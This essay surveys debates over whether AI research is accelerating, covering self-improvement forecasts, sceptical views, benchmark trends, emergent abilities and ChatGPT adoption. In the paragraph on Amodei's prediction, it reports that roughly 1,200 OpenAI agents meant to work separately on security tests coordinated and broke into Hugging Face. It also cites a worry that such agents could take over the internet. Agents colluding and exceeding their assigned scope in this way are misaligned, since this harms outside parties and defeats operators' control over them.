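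Step 5 is the most doubtful. Clark grants that a few human ideas, such as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), made later work much more efficient, and he doesn't think AI can produce ideas like that yet. Mathematicians tried a Gemini model on around 700 open problems left by Paul Erdős, got 13 solutions and found one of them interesting. Clark also notes that nothing as striking has followed "Move 37", the move by Google DeepMind's AlphaGo that surprised Go experts in 2016.

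Because of these doubts, he puts the chance that a frontier model trains its own successor at only 30% for 2027, rising to about 60% by the end of 2028. If it hasn't happened by then, he'll conclude that the current approach has a fundamental deficiency and that people will have to invent a way past it, which is a clearer commitment than most participants in this debate make.

Even if a model trains its successor alone by 2028, that would not by itself show that progress is accelerating, because the model could take longer than people would have. Clark himself expects uncreative systems to advance more slowly than creative ones. Self-improvement would speed up only if the automated work were also faster or better than the work it replaces, and improved with each generation. Clark does expect it to speed up, and in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) he said that, if anything, "the speed will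 accelerate further".

#### The guarded version

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September 2026, makes a more careful case. The 22 researchers who wrote it include Clark, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work on neural networks. In the feedback loop they describe, better AI enlarges the research workforce. They concentrate on software because a company can put an improved model to work almost at once, whereas new chips need factories that take years to build.

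Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs, a single company's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. Even if efficiency then improved no faster than it does now, the automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

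Whether this speeds up progress or fades out depends on the returns to research, $r$, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Suppose AI does all the research, and the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to efficiency. Each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much work as the one before. If $r$ is 1, the last doubling also doubled the number of researchers, so the next takes as long. If $r$ is 2, it quadrupled the number of researchers, so the next takes half as long. If $r$ is 0.5, it multiplied the number of researchers by only 1.4, so the next takes 1.4 times as long.

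Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If $r$ stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance at ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation. But the estimates come from limited data, and the calculation starts from full automation, which no company has reached.

They also discuss what else might get in the way, and the evidence is uneven:

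- Research needs computers for experiments. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. Nobody knows whether they do.
- The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace past 2028. Reinforcement learning gets around this in mathematics and programming, but biology may need slow laboratory work.
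- Some research tasks may prove hard to automate, and there is no good data on which ones.
- Training runs can take three months or more, and faster thinking doesn't directly shorten them.

They conclude that gains from AI have "not yet reached the threshold" for an explosion but are probably approaching it. This is compatible with Amodei's claim, because he was describing assisted acceleration that has started, while they were asking when the loop could sustain itself. But the paper, which senior people at both OpenAI and Anthropic signed, doesn't support the stronger claim that an explosion is under way.

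#### What it expects of 2027 and 2028

Chan and colleagues report that, in some tentative extrapolations, AI will be able to complete AI research projects by mid-2028 that take people months. Others expect faster progress. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI writes code better than the best human programmers by March 2027 and superintelligence arrives around the end of that year. The group presented the scenario as one plausible path and has since revised its dates.

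In November 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Ajeya Cotra replied in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the gains compound, a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment and was writing for herself.

Amodei made a narrower prediction about danger. In July, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately on security tests coordinated and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share models. In September, he worried that a similar group of agents could be capable of taking over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027. If no such attack happens, his prediction could still be right, because it was about what agents would be able to do, and he hoped they would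 not do it.

The acceleration view would look doubtful if AI took over more and more of the research while the capability index returned to its old slope. The companies may make this test less reliable by slowing down on purpose. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model from November to at least January, and it now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for "speed limits" of this kind in law. If each generation took three months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 15% at most, which couldn't hide a strong feedback loop. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends could nearly double the cycle, and a slow year under that rule would be hard to interpret.

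### AI speeds up research as older tools did

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, accepts most of the evidence above and draws a different conclusion. He works at OpenAI but writes in his own name. In November 2026 he distinguished two kinds of recursion. In *weak recursion*, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. In *strong recursion*, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. Ball thinks that this has never happened with any technology. His argument then goes:

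1. Weak recursion is normal, and it has driven much of technological history.
2. AI companies now practise it on a large and growing scale.
3. People still decide what the companies work on. METR measured progress on "well-specified tasks", and Ball suspects that human researchers and managers usually do the specifying.
4. The AI agents run on chips that the companies have to buy. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up, but companies have also enormously increased the computing power they use for coding, experiments and analysis.
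5. The speed-up is therefore what one would expect from heavy investment in a powerful tool, and there is almost no evidence of strong recursion.

Step 4 corrects the claim that AI is speeding itself up. If a company doubles the number of agents working on research, some of the extra progress comes from the agents' ability and some from the money that paid for them. People who believe in a self-sustaining loop need to show that better models would speed up research even if the company's spending on research compute stopped growing. They have a partial answer, since more efficient software lets the same chips run more agents. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*, two of Anthropic's own leaders, Clark and Marina Favaro, argued that chip production, power grids and bandwidth may now limit AI progress more than intelligence does.

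#### How much faster Ball thought research could get

Ball tried to estimate the size of the effect in an earlier essay, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from early 2026. He imagined a company with 1,000 research staff, of whom 800 look for improvements within the current approach and 200 look for new approaches. Automation gives the 800 vast extra help. The benefit to the other 200 is less clear, because current models rarely have great research ideas, though they can test a person's idea in far more ways than a human team could. Colleagues also have to argue over which projects get the computers, and Ball expects that to be much harder to automate than coding.

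Ball started from Amodei's estimate that one company's human researchers raise efficiency about fourfold each year. If gains grew in proportion to the number of researchers, ten times as many would bring a fortyfold gain. Ball thought that unlikely, since people had probably already found most of the practical improvements they could. He suggested that the yearly gain might be eightfold, or only 4.8-fold.

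These outcomes are closer together than they look. Efficiency gains multiply, so they are naturally measured in doublings, and a fourfold gain is two doublings.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Doublings per year | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (people alone) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 4.8-fold | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 8-fold | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 40-fold | 5.3 | 2.7 |

Cotra estimates that software progress would have to run two to three times as fast as before to double the pace of overall progress. So if METR is right about Anthropic, and software accounts for the difference, progress there in 2026 was already close to or within the range that Ball had considered unlikely. Ball's figures were illustrations, and some of the speed-up may have had other causes, but the comparison suggests that diminishing returns had less effect in 2026 than he expected.

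#### Fast progress without a sudden jump

*Takeoff speeds*, a 2018 essay by AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, argues that even a very powerful feedback loop should start gradually. Christiano expects someone to build an AI that is mediocre at improving AI before anyone builds one that is excellent at it, because many people are trying and even a mediocre one is worth a lot of money. The mediocre version would speed up research a little, the next one would speed it up more, and the world would change a great deal before the excellent one arrived.

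Christiano expected world output to double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output that grows 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%, so the common name for this view, "slow takeoff", is misleading. The prediction is about world output, so a burst of progress inside one AI company doesn't test it.

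Christiano's account also fits the acceleration view quite well. Today's AI-assisted research looks much like the mediocre stage he described, which he expected to lead to something far more powerful. He disagrees with people who expect a sudden jump, but Amodei and Clark's arguments don't depend on one.

#### What Ball's distinction leaves open

Weak and strong recursion differ in who is in charge, but that doesn't determine how fast either can go. If people keep choosing every research goal and this takes up 5% of the time on each project, AI could still make the project up to twenty times faster, by the same arithmetic as for Thorstad's bottlenecks. Research with a person involved in every cycle can therefore accelerate for quite a while before human decisions limit it. Ball largely accepts this. He says weak recursion could bring faster gains over the coming year or so than any so far,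 along with serious risks in areas such as biology and cryptography. He also thinks letting AI control its own development without practical human oversight would be a bad idea.

On his view, progress could be rapid in 2027 and 2028, but it would depend on investment. Very large data centres are coming into use, and he expected them to speed up progress even without automated research. If companies cut their spending on chips, progress should slow noticeably. It would be strong evidence against his view if progress kept accelerating at a company whose total computing power had stopped growing, or if an AI system chose its own research programme and trained a better successor. His claim that strong recursion isn't happening could be right in 2026 and wrong by 2028, and we can't predict whether that will happen from the history of iron or railways.

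He also warns that AI research could speed up a lot without the public noticing, because most people already can't keep up with new models. Similarly, someone standing beside a road can see that a car is going very fast but may not be able to tell 200 miles per hour from 300.

### Benchmarks overstate ability, and adoption takes time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the most developed sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades and stayed under human control. They distinguish between inventing new methods, making useful products, and people and organisations adopting those products. These happen at different speeds, and benchmarks mostly measure invention.

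They start from the difference between passing a test and doing a job. GPT-4 did well on the American bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. The parts of a job that are easiest to test are often also the easiest for a language model, so a rising score can lead people to overestimate how much of the job AI can do.

The next obstacle is reliability. A tool that works most of the time may be good enough for drafting emails but not for treating patients. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When researchers checked it in real hospitals, they found that it had missed about two-thirds of cases and given doctors many false alarms. After failures like that, hospitals and regulators want long trials, which even a more capable model has to go through.

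Even a reliable tool brings little benefit until people reorganise their work around it. When factory owners first bought electric motors, they often just put one where the steam engine had been. The large gains came when they redesigned their factories to give each machine its own motor, which took several decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace because companies, professions and laws change slowly.

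They also argue that the speed of invention is limited. Some knowledge comes only from using a technology in the world. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, couldn't learn everything in simulation and needed many years on real roads, where rare events can kill people. Adding researchers may not help much. The number of AI papers has grown enormously, but many researchers work on the same popular ideas.

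#### LeCun and Marcus on the limits of language models

Yann LeCun's objection is more technical. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio, but disagrees with both about where language models lead. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that an intelligent machine needs an internal model of the world to predict the results of its actions and plan ahead. He expects machines to reach human-level intelligence eventually, but doesn't think systems trained mainly to predict text will do so. He has a financial interest in this view because he founded a company to develop an alternative design.

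The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks do well on problems similar to their training examples and fail unpredictably on others. He wants to combine them with systems that follow explicit rules. Today's research agents already write programs, run them and use the results, and Marcus counts such combinations as a step toward what he proposes. If he is right about that, his argument against pure neural networks gives little reason to expect these agents to stop improving.

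Marcus has also attacked Anthropic's motives. When its leaders suggested slowing down in June, he told Outlook Business that they wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take", with the company's share sale in mind. Anthropic has since delayed the training of a model by at least six weeks, which is a real sacrifice, though far short of a pause. Even if Marcus is right about the motive, that isn't evidence of whether the models are improving faster.

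#### How far the sceptical case reaches

Supporters of the acceleration view accept some of the criticism of benchmarks. Chan and colleagues note that high scores may not bring real gains in productivity, and they cite a study which found that human maintainers would reject many of the code changes that pass SWE-bench. This weakens Clark's claim that the test is a reliable guide to coding ability in general, but the overall trend remains. If maintainers rejected half of the passing changes, the best score would fall from 94% to about 47%, still far above the 2% of 2023.

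Chan and colleagues also concede that even superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technology, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval take time. Clark likewise expects AI to run into slow steps such as drug trials. So it's quite possible that AI research accelerates sharply while hospitals, courts and building sites change at an ordinary pace.

The sceptical case is weakest when applied to AI companies. They don't need a regulator's permission to let a model write their code. They know their own work well, have plenty of data about it and can often measure success within hours. The lesson about factories applies less to a company that can change its tools every week. To rule out fast self-improvement there, sceptics need to identify limits specific to AI research, such as too little computing power for experiments or a lack of original ideas.

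On this view, 2027 and 2028 will bring better models and more use, but no sudden change in how most institutions work. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI methods may improve quickly and that the eventual effects could be as large as those of the Industrial Revolution, but they expect those effects to unfold over decades. They would have to give up their central claim if organisations in many industries handed high-stakes work to AI within a year or two and it went well. A doubling of world output in four years would refute it even more clearly. LeCun's claim can be tested separately by checking whether systems built around language models can plan reliably in unfamiliar physical settings.

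### What the forecasts are about

Forecasts of "advanced AI" can differ by decades because forecasters mean different events by the term. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction and is far from a system that builds its own successor. The company aims to have an automated "researcher" by March 2028, but this is its own target rather than a neutral forecast.

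The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), shows how much the definition matters. It surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the 69-year gap comes largely from the wording. The survey also predates the models now in dispute.

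| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (2025 scenario) | AI programs better than the best people | March 2027 |
| OpenAI (target) | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Extrapolations reported by Chan and colleagues | AI completes AI research projects that take people months | Mid-2028 |
| Clark | A frontier model trains its successor without people | 30% for 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
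| Grace and colleagues (2023 survey) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues (2023 survey) | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |

The first four events concern work that AI companies do on computers, while the survey covered all human work. Someone could accept both Clark's 60% and the survey's 2047 without contradiction, but they would have to believe that automated AI research won't quickly lead to machines that can do everything else. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor think.

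None of the six events is itself an acceleration. AI could reach any of them on a steady trend, and research could double in speed before AI reached the first. It is therefore more useful to compare the views on what they say about the pace of progress and its causes:

| Point of dispute | Self-reinforcing acceleration | AI as an ordinary input | AI as normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has progress left its old trend? | Yes, since about mid-2026 | Probably, and it may go faster still | On benchmarks perhaps, in real work much less |
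| How much does AI help researchers? | A great deal, and more with each model | A great deal, on tasks that people set | Less than test scores suggest |
| What caused the speed-up? | Mainly AI's work on AI | AI together with heavy spending on chips | Mainly progress on things that are easy to test |
| Will the gains compound? | Probably, unless companies or governments slow them down | Yes, as far as capital and chips allow | Only slowly, because invention has speed limits |
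| What happens in the wider world? | Very large changes, possibly within a few years | Large benefits and risks, with people in charge | Large changes over decades |

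## Whether ChatGPT was a break in what AI could do

When people say that AI has broken with the past, they usually mean ChatGPT. OpenAI put it online on 30 November 2022, and within weeks people who had never used a language model were writing letters and school essays with it. It was new to them, but that doesn't show whether it could do much that earlier models couldn't. The models of that period are now outdated, and in October 2026 OpenAI withdrew even GPT-4, ChatGPT's much stronger successor, from its service for developers.

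### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion adjustable numbers and had learned only to continue a text. If a user typed the start of a news story, it wrote the rest. If a user typed a question, it might answer or add four more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. People who knew this wrote prompts that looked like the start of a document in which the answer came next.

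Instruction training removed most of this difficulty. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT, which they made from GPT-3 as follows:

1. People wrote good responses to a set of prompts, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. People ranked several of the model's responses to the same prompt, and a second model learned to predict their rankings.
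3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the first model towards responses that the second one scored highly.

Human raters preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which was over a hundred times bigger. The smaller model stored less knowledge but was much better at using it to do what people asked. A model could therefore become far more useful without gaining knowledge.

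The GPT-3.5 models came next. VentureBeat's launch-day report, *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, quotes an account of how two of them were trained. The model text-davinci-002 learned from human-written answers and highly rated samples of model output, while text-davinci-003, released the same week as ChatGPT, went through full reinforcement learning from human rankings.

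ChatGPT was closely related to these models. According to OpenAI (2022), its underlying model finished training in early 2022, and the later tuning used the same methods as InstructGPT with somewhat different data. Trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's sides of conversations, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had turned into dialogue. The resulting model could answer follow-up questions and admit mistakes, and users could try it free on a web page. OpenAI called it a research preview and warned that it "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers".

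Meta had already opened a free chat page in August 2022 for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot as large as GPT-3, but it never attracted an audience comparable to ChatGPT's. Free access therefore can't be the whole explanation for ChatGPT's popularity. ChatGPT was the first to offer the public a well-tuned model on an easy-to-use page.

GPT-4 followed in March 2023. According to OpenAI's system card, a document on the model's risks, GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. The public therefore saw the two models within 15 weeks of each other, although their training had ended roughly half a year apart, and this made progress look faster than it was.

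Training compute also grew at its usual rate between GPT-3 and GPT-4. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, by OpenAI's count. *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023) gives an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. That is a 67-fold increase in under three years, or about 4.5-fold a year, in line with the four- to fivefold annual growth for frontier models at the time.

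### A test with time horizons

METR's time horizons reach back far enough to test for a jump. *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that reproduces METR's original data, gives these early values:

| Model | Date on the chart | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2.4 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 8.9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes |

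ChatGPT doesn't appear in the series. The GPT-3.5 entry is dated more than eight months before ChatGPT's launch, so the series shows no advance in November 2022.

Only the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 might be a jump. METR lowered its estimate of GPT-4's horizon to 3.5 minutes when it enlarged its set of tasks in 2026. Going from GPT-3.5's 36 seconds to 3.5 minutes takes about 2.5 doublings, and the two models were released 364 days apart. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days, the horizon would have doubled 1.9 times in that period. GPT-4 was therefore about two-thirds of a doubling, or between four and five months, ahead of the trend.

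I wouldn't be a fair calculation, though, to stop there.

The GPT-3.5 value comes from the original tasks and the lower GPT-4 value from the enlarged set, because METR didn't retest the oldest models. On the original tasks, GPT-4 was about eight months ahead of the trend. The result depends even more on the starting point. The previous step, from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, took nearly 22 months and brought only two doublings, when the trend would have given more than three. GPT-4 was almost exactly on trend when measured from GPT-3 on the original tasks.

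The 196-day trend also includes models up to 2025, which nobody could have known about in 2023. AI Impacts compares each advance only with what came before it. From GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, the horizon doubled about every 287 days, and GPT-4 looks much more impressive against that slower pace:

| Starting model and assumed trend | GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes | GPT-4 at 5.4 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, doubling every 196 days | 4 months behind | On trend |
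| GPT-3.5, doubling every 196 days | 4 months ahead | 8 months ahead |
| GPT-3.5, doubling every 287 days | 12 months ahead | 18 months ahead |

The horizon estimates are imprecise. METR's confidence interval for GPT-4 on the enlarged set runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, so even if the GPT-3.5 value were exact, GPT-4 could be anywhere from three months behind the 196-day trend to eleven months ahead of it.

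GPT-3.5's value of 36 seconds is far from exact, because it falls in a gap between two sets of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used one set of tasks that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Its other tasks take about a minute or longer, and many require the model to work on a computer. No model from before 2023 solved any of the longer tasks, so the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 coincides with a change in the kind of test.

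OpenAI had also retired the original models before METR ran its tests, so Kwa and colleagues used later replacements and kept the old dates. OpenAI's *davinci-002* lists a knowledge cutoff of September 2021 for the GPT-3 replacement, more than a year after the date on the chart. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* recommends the GPT-3.5 replacement as a substitute for text-davinci-003 and other older models. If it was about as capable as text-davinci-003, which dates from November 2022, the step to GPT-4 took only three and a half months. GPT-4 would then be about 13 months ahead of the 196-day trend.

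GPT-4 may have been about a year ahead of the trend, or not ahead at all. Any lead it had was gone by May 2024, when GPT-4o had a time horizon of about 6 minutes in METR's tests. Doubling every 196 days from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes would have brought the horizon to 16 minutes by then. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the lasting change of pace to April 2024, well over a year after ChatGPT's release.

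### Forecasters and researchers were surprised

METR built the time horizon measure afterwards. Predictions recorded beforehand give better evidence of a break, and some of them were badly wrong.

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. They hadn't expected a score that high until 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, they expected 57.1%, and the best model got 67.5%. Steinhardt reported the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) and noted that progress on resisting deliberately misleading images had been slower than forecast.

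The MATH result was a real surprise. Scores often rise fastest in the middle of a benchmark's range, which might explain some of the error. But on the logistic scale that the capability index uses, the gain was still nearly four times what the forecasters had expected. Part of the gain came from Google having its model, Minerva, write 64 solutions to each problem and taking the most common final answer. With a single attempt per problem, Minerva scored 33.6%, still well above the forecast.

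But both record scores came before ChatGPT, and neither came from OpenAI. If progress on these tests broke from its trend, it did so by June 2022, when few people outside the field were following AI.

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 about when machines would be able to do every task. The forecast barely moved between the first two surveys, from 2061 to 2060, but the 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, brought it forward to 2047. That survey also brought the forecast for every occupation forward, from 2164 to 2116.

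The definitions stayed the same, so differences in wording don't explain a shift of 13 or 48 years. But the progress that changed researchers' opinions may have happened earlier. A vision researcher who first tried a language model in December 2022 could learn about several years of progress in one evening. The shift is good evidence that many researchers had underestimated language models, but weaker evidence that the models improved unusually fast that year.

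### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Some researchers also thought that language models gain abilities abruptly as they grow. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes, and then scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The paper lists dozens of tasks with a similar pattern.

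Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer consists of ten symbols, and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If the errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the chance of getting one symbol right, raised to the tenth power:

| Chance that each symbol is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
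|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column rises steadily, but someone who saw only the right column would think the ability appeared suddenly at about 80%. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many symbols were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, they also found that small models were already doing slightly better than chance. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough rule.

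Wei answered in a 2023 blog post that for arithmetic, people care about the strict rule. A calculator that gets nine digits out of ten right is no use for paying bills. This seems correct about usefulness, and it is compatible with the smooth underlying curve. An employer might see no value in models for years and then a great deal in a single release, even though the models had been improving steadily.

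Later work suggests that scoring doesn't explain everything. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until that measure passed a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit. OpenAI's researchers predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. But on one reasoning task, where larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, GPT-4 unexpectedly reversed the pattern.

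Even a real threshold on one task doesn't have to produce a break in AI as a whole. These papers plot ability against a model's size, training compute or skill at predicting text, not over time. A new model ten times bigger than a company's last one may pass several thresholds at once. But other tasks have thresholds at other sizes, so the average over hundreds of tasks can still rise smoothly.

### How quickly people started using it

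The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed access to language models, and public attention followed almost immediately. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), OpenAI announced a million users after five days, and the bank UBS estimated about 100 million monthly users for January 2023. In a Pew Research Center survey of March 2023, 58% of American adults had heard of ChatGPT, but only 14% had tried it.

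IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, also collected the weekly figures that OpenAI has published since then:

| Date | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| December 2024 | 300 million |
| February 2025 | 400 million |
| July 2025 | About 700 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | Over 900 million |
| August 2026 | Over 1 billion |
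| September–October 2026 | 1.2 billion |

The number of ChatGPT users doubled in nine months, then in six, then in eight. The quickest doubling came two years after the launch, when the product was already famous. These figures come from OpenAI, which has been using them to raise money. Over 100 million users, about one in twelve, now pay.

Comparisons with earlier products are often careless. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that Facebook took six years to reach its first billion users, while The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* reports eight and a half. The longer figure is right, since Facebook opened in February 2004 and announced the billion in October 2012. Facebook counted monthly users, so its billion was an easier target than ChatGPT's billion weekly users. But only about 2.5 billion people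 were online in 2012, compared with about 6 billion in 2025. Facebook had therefore reached about 40% of internet users, while ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users are about 20%.

PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) makes a closer comparison by using apps' monthly users. ChatGPT's app took three years to reach a billion, while Google Maps, TikTok, Instagram and YouTube each took five to eight. Rival chatbots have also grown quickly. Google reported a billion monthly users for its Gemini app in August 2026, and Meta had reported over a billion for its assistant a year earlier, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*. Both companies can promote their assistants in products that billions of people already use.

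In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) compared the spread of generative AI (AI that produces text, images and the like) with that of older technologies. They surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's launch, and found that about 39% had used generative AI. The internet had reached about 20% two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and the personal computer about 20% three years after IBM's first model. The difference was much smaller at work. In a later version of the paper, they concluded that generative AI had spread through workplaces about as fast as the personal computer had.

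The head start at home arose because most people didn't have to buy anything new to use ChatGPT. In 1984, a household had to spend a large sum to get a computer, and in 1995 it needed a computer, a modem and a subscription to use the internet. By 2022, most Americans already carried a device that could open ChatGPT, and the site was free. The speed of adoption therefore reflects forty years of spending on computers and networks as well as the quality of the model.

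User growth can slow even as capability improves. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of three and a half hours in METR's tests, well above that of any earlier model. ChatGPT's growth slowed that autumn after a user backlash against the new model, and it reached a billion weekly users about seven months later than OpenAI had projected, according to PYMNTS.

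## Whether progress sped up between 2024 and 2026

The evidence for a break in the trend in 2024 is much stronger than for one in 2022. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The score rose roughly 15 points a year after that date, which implies about 8 points a year before it.

Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to scores up to December 2025, choosing both slopes and the date where the lines meet to match the scores as closely as possible. This method gives a date even if the change was gradual, and the date can fall before whatever caused the change. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024. A line through that score rising 15 points a year would be at 130 in February 2024, although no model reached 130 until June.

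Here are some of the models that set records on the index, with the yearly pace between each one and the one before it:

| Model | Release | Score | Points a year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 3 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.9 | 26 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 11 |
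| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, now top the index. Neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when Hong tried them on the institute's own work.

The pace in the last column swings a lot because single scores can be off by four or five points. The best simple description of the scores is a quick climb in the second half of 2024, followed by a steady pace nearly twice the old one. Two other simple explanations miss by more than the error in a single score. A straight line from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra would put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 141, which is 11 points too high. A jump in late 2024 followed by a return to 8 points a year would put GPT-6 Astra at 156, which is 11 points too low.

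The index shows no second speed-up after that. If the pace had doubled again after GPT-5, the record in September 2026 would have been about 182. A smaller change could easily go undetected, because an error of four or five points in GPT-6 Astra's score would allow any pace from about 12 to 20 points a year. On OpenAI's own version of the index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 on Epoch AI's version. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), gives both figures. The two versions may not use quite the same scale, but the 17% difference between them is far smaller than a doubling.

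In Epoch AI's wider comparison of eight curves, several often predict new results about equally well, so the trend could have another shape. It is fairly certain that something changed in 2024, but it is unclear whether the new pace is constant or slowly rising.

### How far ahead o1-preview was

The sharpest step in the record came with OpenAI's o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model. It scored 5.9 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come out less than three months earlier. How large that jump looks depends on the rate of progress it is compared with.

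Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record rose by 3.3 points a year. At that pace, o1-preview's 5.9-point gain would have taken about 1.8 years, so the model arrived about a year and a half early. At the 8 points a year implied by Epoch AI's fit, the gain would have taken nine months, so the model was only about half a year early.

The half-year figure is more believable. GPT-4 was far ahead of its rivals when it came out, so any trend line that starts with it looks flat. Even the half-year figure is uncertain, because it amounts to about four points on the index, which is roughly the error on one score.

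Either figure is very small by historical standards. At 8 points a year, o1-preview would have needed a score of about 212 to reach AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, far above any existing model. The *Great Eastern* was 11 years ahead of trend even on the curve that gives it the smallest lead.

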